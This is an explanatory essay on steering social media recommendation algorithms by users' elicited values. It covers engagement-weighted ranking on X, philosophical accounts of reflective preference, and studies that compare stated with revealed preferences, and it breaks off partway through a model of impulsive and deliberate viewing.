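# Eliciting Human Values to Steer Social Media Recommendation Algorithms

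## How a feed is ranked and where values enter

A social media feed is the stream of posts a person sees on opening Facebook, TikTok, X or a similar service. Far more posts exist than anyone could read, so each service uses a recommender system, software that picks a small number of posts for each user and puts them in order. Most of these systems rely heavily on predictions of whether the user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. People often do things on a feed that they would not defend afterwards, and some researchers have asked whether these systems could rank posts by what users would say they value after thinking about it. This requires a way to get people to express their preferences or values in a form software can use, which researchers call elicitation, and a way to turn the answers into an order of posts.

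Steering a feed by people's values can fail in several ways. The questionnaire or interview may measure those values badly. Even if it measures them well, the new feed may hardly differ from the old one. And a feed that works exactly as designed may still leave its users no better off. Evidence about one of these problems is of little use in judging the others.

### From a pool of posts to a screen

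*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence that many large recommenders share. Moderation first removes posts that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, candidate generation narrows the remaining pool, which can contain billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit that user. Ranking then gives each candidate a ranking score. Finally, the recommender compares the top posts with one another and adjusts the selection, for instance to stop a single topic from filling the screen.

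Outsiders know more about X's ranking system than about any other platform's, because X has published parts of its code several times since March 2023. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the finished timeline in the 2025 release back to the components that produce it. They found that the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts the user doesn't, then scores and filters them and mixes the remaining posts with advertisements. They also found 13 places where the running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had withheld. A fuller release in August 2026 included the ranking weights, though Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict rule violations. The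 figures below come from X's own disclosures and describe only that platform at particular dates.

The ranking stage does most of the personalising. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026), X's 2023 system fed several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past behaviour into a neural network. The network estimated the probability that the user would reply to the post, repost it, like it, click on the author's profile, and so on. The current model makes about sixty such predictions per post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the August 2026 code. The blogger used an AI tool to read the repository.

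### The weighted sum

To sort the posts, the system has to collapse each list of predictions into one number. The usual way is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here each p is the predicted probability that the user takes a given action on the post, and each w is the weight the platform attaches to that action. Li and Gao point out that the probabilities and weights differ in kind. The probabilities are forecasts that engineers can check against what the user does, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each action is worth. A company can test a weight only against a further goal, such as getting people to come back the next day, and somebody has to choose that goal, called the ranking objective.

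In a hypothetical example, two posts compete for the top of one user's feed. Post A is a hostile political post, and Post B is a careful explainer. The platform weights a like at 1 and a reply at 10.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (hostile political post) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.02 |
| Post B (careful explainer) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.08 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.18 |

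Post A ranks first by a wide margin, although the user is four times as likely to like post B. It stays first unless a reply counts for less than two-thirds of a like. Hostile political posts can therefore reach the top without anyone at the platform wanting them there, because the ranking rewards replies and the user tends to argue.

The ten-to-one ratio is realistic. Li and Gao report that X's 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, and that the weights published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5, ten times the weight of a like. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on that release, also lists weights of 1 for a repost, 20 for copying the post's link, and −234 for reporting the post to moderators.

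The weights multiply the chance that this viewer will act on a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already collected. X's engineers added a comment to clarify this after readers of the code quickly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov explains that a report needs a huge weight to affect the score at all because it is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Even a small chance of a report can still change the order of posts. On the scale of the example, a report would weigh −468, so a chance of only 0.0018 that this user reports post A would drop it below post B.

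People also reply to posts without quarrelling. Li and Gao class replies as the slower, more thoughtful kind of reaction. Among posts with the same total engagement in their collection about the 2024 US election, replies made up 46.4% of engagement for posts linking to high-credibility sources and 33.0% for posts linking to low-credibility ones. Post A is therefore only one of several kinds of post that draw many replies. The score does not distinguish between them, because a predicted reply adds the same amount whether the user is about to thank the author or insult them.

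X then adjusts the summed scores. It multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75, which would lower post A to 0.765, still well ahead. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Another step spreads out similar posts. These rules add variety to the feed but do not change the weight the platform gives to a reply.

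### Why engagement became the usual ingredient

Engagement is recorded behaviour on a platform, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Stray and colleagues apply the term only to behaviours that people expect to track value for the user, the company or someone else, so engagement has been a proxy for value from the beginning.

Early recommenders used a more direct measure. GroupLens, built in the mid-1990s for readers of the discussion network Usenet, asked people to rate posts with a single keystroke and tried to predict which ones they would rate highly, as Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts. Behavioural data then displaced ratings. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) explains why, although it argues that behavioural data alone is insufficient. Such data is plentiful because users produce it without having to answer questions, and it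 predicts future behaviour very well. In many applications it also produces recommendations that users respond to more, which brings in short-term revenue. The paper cites the practitioner Amatriain's view, based on experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that behavioural signals beat explicit ones "almost always".

Part of that record is circular, because a system trained on behaviour has an advantage when it is also judged on behaviour. Companies usually test a change by giving it to some users and not others, then comparing what the two groups do. The main measures are figures such as daily active users and sessions per day, according to *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023).

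Engagement is central to how most feeds are ranked, but few large feeds use it alone. To fight clickbait, Facebook surveyed users about individual posts and built models to demote the ones people disliked but would probably click on anyway. Bernstein and colleagues use this example to argue that the common criticism that feeds "optimise for engagement" is incomplete.

The choice of data involves an older distinction from economics between revealed and stated preferences. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from their behaviour, and a stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. If the user in the example answers hostile posts every evening but says in a survey that they would like fewer of them, the two preferences conflict. Ekstrand and Willemsen offer two possible explanations. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case the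 feed should rely on behaviour. Or the user may be unhappy with the behaviour and want to change it, in which case a feed that learns from it strengthens the habit they are trying to drop. Clicks alone do not show which explanation is right. The researchers also cite a talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix conceded that the company's key measure, people watching films, did not distinguish viewers who get value from the service from those who are addicted to it.

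People can answer a survey as carelessly as they click, so a quick answer may differ from their reflective preference, which is what they would endorse after considering it with enough information and time. A value is a broader, lasting standard, such as independence or care for others, that a person uses to judge what matters across many choices.

### Where elicited values can enter

People's stated preferences and values can affect a feed through the data, the weights, or a separate reranking of the finished list.

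Values enter through the data when the platform asks some users a question and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Stray and colleagues note that Facebook has asked people whether individual posts were worth their time, and that such surveys reach only a very small fraction of users, which is why prediction is necessary. The platform multiplies the predicted probability of a "yes" by a weight and adds the result to the post's score. Suppose the model gives post A a 0.1 chance of a "yes" and post B, the explainer, a 0.6 chance. With a weight of 2, A scores 1.22 and B scores 1.38, so B moves into first place. With a weight of 1, the scores are 1.12 and 0.78, and A stays first.

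The weights can also change while the predictions stay the same. If the user says they want to argue less, the system might lower their reply weight from 10 to 0.5. Post A would then score 0.07 and post B 0.085. Turning a wish to argue less into a specific weight is itself a hard problem.

Reranking keeps the original score and reorders the posts that the platform has already selected. For example, a language model might judge how strongly each post expresses care for others, and software could then move post B up for a user who ranks that value highly. Outside researchers can try this because it requires access only to the list, not to the platform's predictions. But reranking cannot add a post that candidate generation left out. If careful explainers seldom make it into the first 1,700, reranking could seldom promote them, even with a perfect measure of the user's values. Changing the weights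 has the same limit.

### How the idea took shape

Ekstrand and Willemsen argued early on for listening to users, in a position paper that reported no experiment. They wanted people to have a say in a recommender's purpose, the algorithm it uses, its inputs and how its developers evaluate it. Their suggestions ranged from a "must read" flag for certain friends to systems that help people change their habits, and they hoped recommenders would support a user's "better self".

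Three years later Vendrov and Nixon (2019), in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, took the argument to effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good. They wanted recommenders to aim for "extrapolated volition", meaning what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. They sketched one feed that lets people describe long-term goals in ordinary language, and another that sends users a monthly summary of how they divided their time between topics such as politics and sport, and asks what division they would prefer. They also expected the work to help with the larger problem of aligning artificial general intelligence, because both require machines to learn from human feedback. The essay's design proposals hold up better than its strong opening claims about addiction and political radicalisation. A note added in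 2021 conceded that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", but held that the main argument did not depend on it.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, described cases in which operators had already modified working recommenders. In a broad synthesis first released as a preprint, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) asked what social media recommenders should optimise for, if not engagement. A recommender needs some objective, and a list of harms to avoid does not provide one.

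The 2024 journal version, written by academics and by authors from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, lists candidate values ranging from entertainment and privacy to civic engagement. The authors drew the list from four earlier compilations and a workshop of roughly 40 people, nearly all based in the United States, and they do not claim that it is universal. They acknowledge that some of the values conflict, such as free expression with safety and privacy with usefulness. They describe step by step how to engineer a value into a recommender once someone has chosen it, but they leave how to choose it as an open problem.

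## What it means to value something on reflection

Suppose a nurse called Ruth comes home from late shifts and watches an hour of celebrity gossip on her phone before she sleeps. Her behaviour suggests she loves it, but when a friend asks, she says she would like to watch less. A designer who wants Ruth's feed to follow her reflective preference has to decide what to ask her, and philosophers and psychologists have proposed several options. The choice makes no difference for many people and many posts, but it does for Ruth.

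### Wanting to want something

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Teaching notes from Pomona College define his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch gossip. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a second-order desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves her.

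The difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition matters to anyone who writes surveys. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' cravings so he can understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. Similarly, Ruth might wish she had a taste for Russian novels because her colleagues talk about them, without wanting that taste to guide what she chooses at eleven at night. If the platform asks whether she wishes she were more interested in literature, and fills her feed with it when she says yes, it has mistaken a second-order desire for a volition.

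Frankfurt also compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving but takes the drug anyway, the willing addict is delighted with his condition, and the "wanton" has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. Three viewers of gossip could differ in the same way and leave identical viewing records. The wanton viewer would have no second-order volition to report in a survey unless the question prompted her to form one. If Ruth is an unwilling viewer, then by Frankfurt's standard the gossip goes against what she wants for herself.

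### What a better-informed self would want

Ruth's wish might rest on a mistake. Suppose she blames the gossip for her poor sleep, when in fact her changing shifts cause it and the hour on her phone calms her down. Two other philosophers, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, tried to correct for such errors.

Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly and sees which desires remain. Loeb (1995) sums this up in Brandt's phrase "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask whether he would prefer the new post after going through this process. Ruth would do the same with her gossip, picturing both the next morning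 and the calm she feels at midnight.

Railton imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his situation, along with flawless reasoning about means and ends. This idealized version, A+, then says what he would want A to want if he found himself in A's actual position, which may be quite different from what A+ wants for himself. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows this, may want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead, even though he also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them.

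Murphy (1999) points to two differences between these theories. Brandt requires knowledge only of established facts, while Railton requires full information, and only Railton asks about second-order desires. The second difference matters for Ruth. A fully informed Ruth might be bored by gossip, since she would have nothing left to learn from it. But Railton's question is about the actual Ruth, with her present tastes and the energy she has left at eleven at night. Ruth-Plus can see that the gossip isn't what keeps Ruth awake and that Ruth wouldn't open a novel if she had one. She could well want Ruth to go on watching, although Ruth wants to stop.

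### Hindsight and "shoulds"

Nobody can interview an idealized adviser such as Ruth-Plus. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this type "Ideal Advisor" accounts and allows that they might give a standard for a person's good even if people cannot apply it when making choices. A person looking back on their own choices is a more practical adviser. Railton cites hindsight as evidence that people often desire things out of ignorance or confusion.

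To use hindsight, researchers can collect retrospective ratings by asking people afterwards whether a post or a session was worth it. By then Ruth knows what the hour was like, but not what a different hour would have been like. Her rating may also depend on when she gives it. She might say yes at midnight, when she feels relaxed, and no when her alarm goes off.

Trying the alternative fills part of that gap. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, they used Facebook 22% less than before and reported higher well-being. Morewedge and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the earlier use was habit.

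The same commentary separates "wants", the choices in a conflict that are most rewarding right now, from "shoulds", the choices that are most rewarding in the long run. Recommenders observe people at the moment of decision, so they mostly learn wants. Netflix users, for example, tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. If Ruth has saved eleven documentaries and finished none, her list reflects a should. She can have this conflict without any desire about her desires, simply because she wants to learn about the climate on Sunday afternoon and wants gossip on Tuesday night.

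Not every want is a lapse. Morewedge and colleagues describe a reader who values learning about the economy but feels that entertainment news is all they can handle after work. Ruth may be in the same position, and a documentary at eleven at night may be a bad choice even by her own standards.

### Values are broader than preferences

All of these targets concern one thing, the gossip, while a value applies across many choices. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten values, which each person ranks by importance. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values have similar motives and values far apart tend to conflict. Two pairs of opposites summarise the circle.

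| Part of the circle | Values and their goals | Opposite part |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge) | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that might upset others), tradition (respect for inherited customs) | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control) | Self-transcendence |
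| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | Self-enhancement |

The tenth value, hedonism, means pleasure for oneself and shares elements of both openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence for the circle from samples in 67 nations. Local researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey had missed, but found no further basic value. Schwartz grants that no test could prove the list complete. Vecchione, Davidov and colleagues worked on a later refinement of the theory, which divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

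One act can promote some values and work against others. The European Social Survey (2023), a cross-national survey that includes a version of Schwartz's questionnaire, gives the example of going to church, which may promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Ruth's gossip serves pleasure, and it also serves benevolence if she and her sister message each other about it every night. It works against self-discipline, which appears alongside "enjoying life" in the Common Cause Foundation's (2023) redrawn map of Schwartz's value items. If Ruth puts pleasure and the people close to her well above achievement, her values mildly support the gossip. Because pleasure is one of Schwartz's values, a person's values won't necessarily favour the documentaries.

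That verdict depends on a judgement about what gossip means in Ruth's life, which her ranking of ten abstract goals does not provide. Sagiv and Roccas, in *How Do Values Affect Behavior?*, write that researchers know relatively little about how values affect behaviour. Anyone who builds a feed on Schwartz's list, as some researchers have, has to decide for themselves how posts relate to the values on it.

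So Ruth's second-order volition and her watch list count against the gossip, while full information and her values count in favor of it. Her hindsight depends on the time of day. A reflective preference is closest to Brandt's and Railton's idea, but it requires only enough information rather than full information. This weaker requirement makes reflective preferences measurable, but it also means relying on actual people's answers, which is the source of most of the objections.

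### Does the question create the answer?

Decades of experiments suggest that people often form a preference when asked for one, rather than reporting one they already had. Slovic reviews this work in *The Construction of Preference*. In one study, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose the two about equally often, but when they named a minimum selling price for each bet, they set a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

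The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result with experiments designed around thirteen possible flaws in it, but the reversals persisted. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later traced about 90% of reversals to the change in how people were asked and 10% to circular preferences. More recently, *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation* (Kusev, van Schaik et al., 2022) also found that people reverse their preferences about risk when the method changes.

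Slovic's review offers two explanations: a question about price draws attention to amounts of money, and a question that asks for a choice draws attention to whichever feature is easiest to defend. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. Ruth might likewise choose documentaries over gossip because that is easy to justify, but give gossip fifty minutes when asked to divide an hour between them.

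One reply is that designers can weaken the causes of preference reversals. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when some bets offered prizes such as cinema passes instead of money, and two teams eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A feed can offer repetition and some feedback, but it can hardly impose harsh penalties, so this reply only partly answers the objection.

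The better reply is that people do construct their preferences, and survey designers should help them do it well. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wanted designers to work as "architects" rather than "archaeologists", taking people through the different things at stake before asking for an overall judgement. A designer who works this way can claim to have helped Ruth reach a view she can defend, but not to have discovered what she wanted all along.

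### Answers that sound good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Ruth may say "documentaries" because she would like to be seen as a nurse with serious interests. Value questionnaires raise the same worry, because personal values reflect what people think and state about themselves (Sagiv, Roccas and colleagues, 2017, *Personal values in human life*).

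An experiment in Slovic's review comes close to this problem, although it was designed to compare methods of asking. Julie Irwin and colleagues had people choose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, and also name a cash value for each. As the researchers had predicted, people tended to choose the air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% did both. The suggested explanation is that people look for reasons when they choose, and the reasons for clean air seem nobler. But the price is not necessarily the more honest answer, because people are familiar with prices for computers and not for clean air.

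Letting Ruth answer in private should help, and so should questions that force a trade-off, since she cannot then call everything important. But the most useful check comes from Railton, who writes that we would not believe someone who claimed to value honesty but never felt the least inclination to be honest when it was easy. Documentaries are not easy to watch late at night after a shift, so the platform could put one at the top of Ruth's feed on a free Saturday afternoon. If she still skips it week after week, her answer was probably for show. If she watches it, her choice of gossip late at night was poor evidence that she had been pretending.

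### Who put the reflective self in charge?

Frankfurt's critics ask why second-order desires should take priority. One exercise in the Pomona College notes is to think of someone who would be freer acting on her first-order desires than on her wish to be rid of them. Ruth is an example if her embarrassment about gossip only reflects her mother's scorn for it. The notes also raise the question of why anyone should stop at the second order, since people can have third-order desires about their second-order ones. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's later articles turned to this question, and moved towards the idea that a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her higher-order attitudes and not others. Ruth half enjoys being someone who knows all the gossip, so she doesn't identify wholeheartedly with any of her attitudes towards it.

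A simpler objection is that Ruth doesn't have to sit through the documentary when she fills in a survey at lunchtime, so it is unclear why her answers then should decide what she watches later.

Railton's theory offers what seems the best answer. On his view, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them for him. Lonnie-Plus wants them because he can see those facts. *Ideal Decisions* (2005), a philosophy blog post, compares this to Euthyphro's dilemma, which asks whether the gods love what is good because it is good. If Railton is right, the lunchtime Ruth has authority only to the extent that she knows more than the late-night Ruth, and she sometimes knows less. She may have forgotten how tired she is at eleven. A method that follows Railton's theory would therefore ask the late-night Ruth too.

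This does not settle cases where both know the same facts and still disagree. The designer then has no expert to defer to, and a compromise, such as half an hour of each, is as defensible as siding with either one.

### Paternalism

Paternalism means overriding what someone wants for their own good. Idealised preferences make this very easy. If Ruth-Plus would want Ruth to watch documentaries, the platform can remove the gossip and claim to be giving Ruth what she really wants. Ruth cannot consult Ruth-Plus to dispute this, because Ruth-Plus is imaginary. In practice, someone at the company would be guessing what Ruth-Plus thinks. The "extrapolated volition" that Vendrov and Nixon wanted recommenders to aim for has the same weakness.

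Every feed already steers its users, but that does not justify a company steering them towards its own idea of a good life. Steering is easier to defend if the company uses only preferences that Ruth has actually expressed, shows her what the feed is doing with them, and lets her change her mind at any time. If she has asked for less gossip, a feed that shows her less of it is following her decision, even if it overrides her impulse to read it.

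Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean on a similar problem in medicine. A doctor who informs a patient and asks what she wants is also helping to construct her preference. MacLean concludes that the doctor should do this consciously, with more conversation than usual, and without dominating her. A platform that shows the same restraint will sometimes act on Ruth's mistakes. If Ruth asks for less gossip because she wrongly thinks it ruins her sleep, the platform can tell her what it knows, but should then do as she asks.

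### What would make an answer reflective

A single survey answer shows only what Ruth said once. To call it reflective, researchers would need to check whether her answer stays the same under different conditions, and the obvious first test is to reword the question. If she favours documentaries when asked to choose what to watch, but not when asked to divide up an hour of viewing, her answer depends as much on the wording as on what she values.

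A value held on reflection should also last. Simon (2008) suggests that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later ones. Asking Ruth again after some weeks, and at different times of day, would show whether she had constructed her answer only for the moment. Stability is not enough, though, because prejudices and habits are stable too. Schwartz notes that people typically come to care less about values they have no chance to pursue, with exceptions such as security. If Ruth stopped caring about learning because her shifts leave no room for it, she would give the same answer every month until her shifts changed.

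The next step is to introduce new information, as in Brandt's test but on a scale a researcher could manage. A researcher could show Ruth how long she watched last month and how she slept on nights with and without gossip, then ask her again. Railton noted in 1986 that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to change them, and he thought that measurement would need a "perturbation theory" to allow for this. A simple version is a comparison group that answers twice without seeing any new facts. Only the difference between the groups would count as an effect of the information.

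Last, Ruth should endorse the result after living with it. She could use the new feed for a month, go back to the old one for a month, and say which she wants to keep, ideally without knowing which one the researchers expect her to prefer. This check can mislead if the feed has changed her tastes. Asking her again some time after the trial, when neither feed is fresh in her mind, would partly protect against this.

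## What behaviour reveals about values and what it hides

A platform can rarely run tests like these on anyone, but it has many records of what users like Ruth clicked, watched and answered. It therefore matters how far such records differ from what people say they want. Three studies have measured this gap, and they find it in rather different places.

### The tweets people got and the tweets they wanted

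In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023. Their 806 American participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them, and hid the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read all these tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 usable surveys according to an earlier version of the paper (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

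The chronological list helps account for people's choices about whom to follow. Someone's ranked timeline may be full of angry tweets simply because they follow angry people, and comparing the two lists mostly rules out that explanation. If the algorithm served stated preferences well, people should also have clearly preferred its picks to the newest tweets.

| Measure | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
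|---|---|
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

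The unit is the standard deviation, here the typical spread between participants in their average answers about the chronological tweets. On that scale, the algorithm's picks pleased participants only very slightly more than the most recent tweets did, and its political picks pleased them less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked timeline.

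Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. For each person, they scored roughly twenty tweets 1 for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's picks, and were less partisan and hostile. Some of this difference follows from how the researchers built the feed, since people presumably said no to tweets that had just upset them.

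In the simulated feed, partisanship fell almost entirely because readers saw fewer tweets by their political opponents, and hostility fell almost entirely because they saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. By contrast, Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preference on Facebook reduced the share of posts from a person's own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose, and not just on an impulse that reflection would correct, in which case better elicitation will not remove the preference.

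The researchers also tried a variant that used hostility towards the other side to break ties. It sharply cut hostile tweets without showing readers more from their own side. But the researchers chose that rule themselves rather than basing it on what participants had said they wanted.

The simulation could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter had chosen half of them for engagement. The pool may therefore have included few civil tweets from political opponents, which people might have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. And a yes or no to one tweet among twenty is a stated preference, which isn't necessarily what the person would want on reflection.

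### Likes agree with people's values better than replies do

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared X users' feeds with their broader values. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. They recorded how important each person considered the 19 values in the refined version of Schwartz's theory, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They then estimated which values made a post by a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and called this effect amplification.

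Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the 19 values match. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The values expressed in posts from accounts people followed correlated moderately with those people's own values (0.302), while the values that X amplified correlated negatively with them (−0.150). X's algorithm favoured posts expressing conformity to rules, societal security and tradition, and held back posts expressing care for others and dependability.

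| Compared with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

A replication found −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, so the misalignment seems reliable for Democrats but may not exist for Republicans. Participants underestimated the misalignment. When Epstein and colleagues asked them which values they thought the algorithm promoted, their answers correlated weakly but positively with their own values in both parties.

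The amplification figures are averages from regressions that pool many users, so they show which values X's feed tends to promote and how those compare with the values a given person considers important. They do not show that X chose badly for each individual.

In the study, likes and reposts agreed with people's values in both parties. Replies were the exception, and on average they went against people's values only among Democrats. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with than with content they like better, which the study did not find for engagement in general. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein says more narrowly that the misalignment shows up when people comment.

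Replies made up 6.8% of the engagement Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X's published 2023 weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The researchers suspect a loop in which Democrats reply to argue with posts they reject, and the algorithm responds by showing them more such posts. They say this is consistent with their data but has not been tested causally. The data on individual behaviour are limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people over 24 hours. If the 6.8% refers to those events, they include only about 65 replies.

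The same paper includes a rival explanation. The posts that drew the most engagement across the platform expressed values closer to Republicans' than to Democrats'. A Democrat's feed could drift away from her values because of what other users like and repost, even if she never replied to anything.

Still, the reply explanation has some support from inside the company. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study by writing that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger. According to 404 Media, he said that X had since multiplied the predictor's influence by 15 for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, and nobody outside X appears to have checked the claim.

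An angry reply can reveal a person's values. Someone may reply to an intolerant post because she cares about tolerance, and her reply is then good evidence of that value. The ranking algorithm errs when it treats her objection as a request for more such posts.

### One minute to scroll, ten coins to spend

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 engaged with and what they said they wanted to see. In a survey, each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. Half of the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy pages and fiercely partisan outlets. Participants then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much of each type they would like in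 an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources, but had engaged with them no more than with the low-quality ones.

The study cannot show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues kept only people who had it. Their criterion was easy to meet, since it included anyone who engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave that category one coin or none. Of the 38 people they assessed, 34 qualified. The two tasks also differed in more than the kind of preference they measured, because people were told to hurry and act on instinct in one but had time to think in the other.

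The interviews that followed are more informative. Participants chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), named the values that should guide that user's feed, and built the feed from 15 posts. The researchers compared each feed with the same posts ranked by their Facebook engagement. By a measure of rank similarity, the participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random feeds did. They also put more trustworthy sources at the top.

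They were also about as politically mixed as the engagement order, which seems to contradict the Twitter audit. I don't think the sample or the task supports a refutation, though. Kim and colleagues deliberately included posts from both sides in the pool, and 30% of the participants were independents. More importantly, the participants were choosing for somebody else. One put Fox News and CNN side by side so the fictional user wouldn't see only one kind of content. A person can think that a young conservative ought to read both sides and still answer no when an opponent's tweet appears in their own timeline.

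Two participants wanted educational and trustworthy feeds but did not know which outlets were reliable, so they favoured the same attention-grabbing posts that the engagement order ranked highly. A researcher who inferred their values from these choices would have seen little sign that they cared about trustworthiness. Choices can hide a value when a person acts on impulse, but also when the person cannot tell which posts serve it.

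### A user with two systems

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model of a person with conflicting preferences to work out when a cleverer analysis of her behaviour can reveal what she wants. The paper compares her to a party guest who keeps eating potato chips. A host who refills the bowl because it is empty may be doing the opposite of what the guest wants, but would be right to refill the salad.

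The model gives the user an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2". Four quantities describe a visit to the app, and their letters are unrelated to those in the ranking score:

- v is the average value of a clip to the deliberate system, for as long as it still wants clips.
- W is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else, such as sleep.
- q is the chance, after each clip, that the deliberate system wants another.
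- p is the chance that a clip appeals to the impulsive system, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A visit then has two phases. In the first, the deliberate system still wants clips. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) clips on average, and each clip brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the user has had enough but keeps watching for as long as the impulsive system is hooked. That adds p/(1 − p) clips on average, and each costs W, because the user gains nothing and loses the time. Adding the phases gives

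average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate system predicts all this, so if the average benefit is negative, the user does not open the app and both figures are zero.

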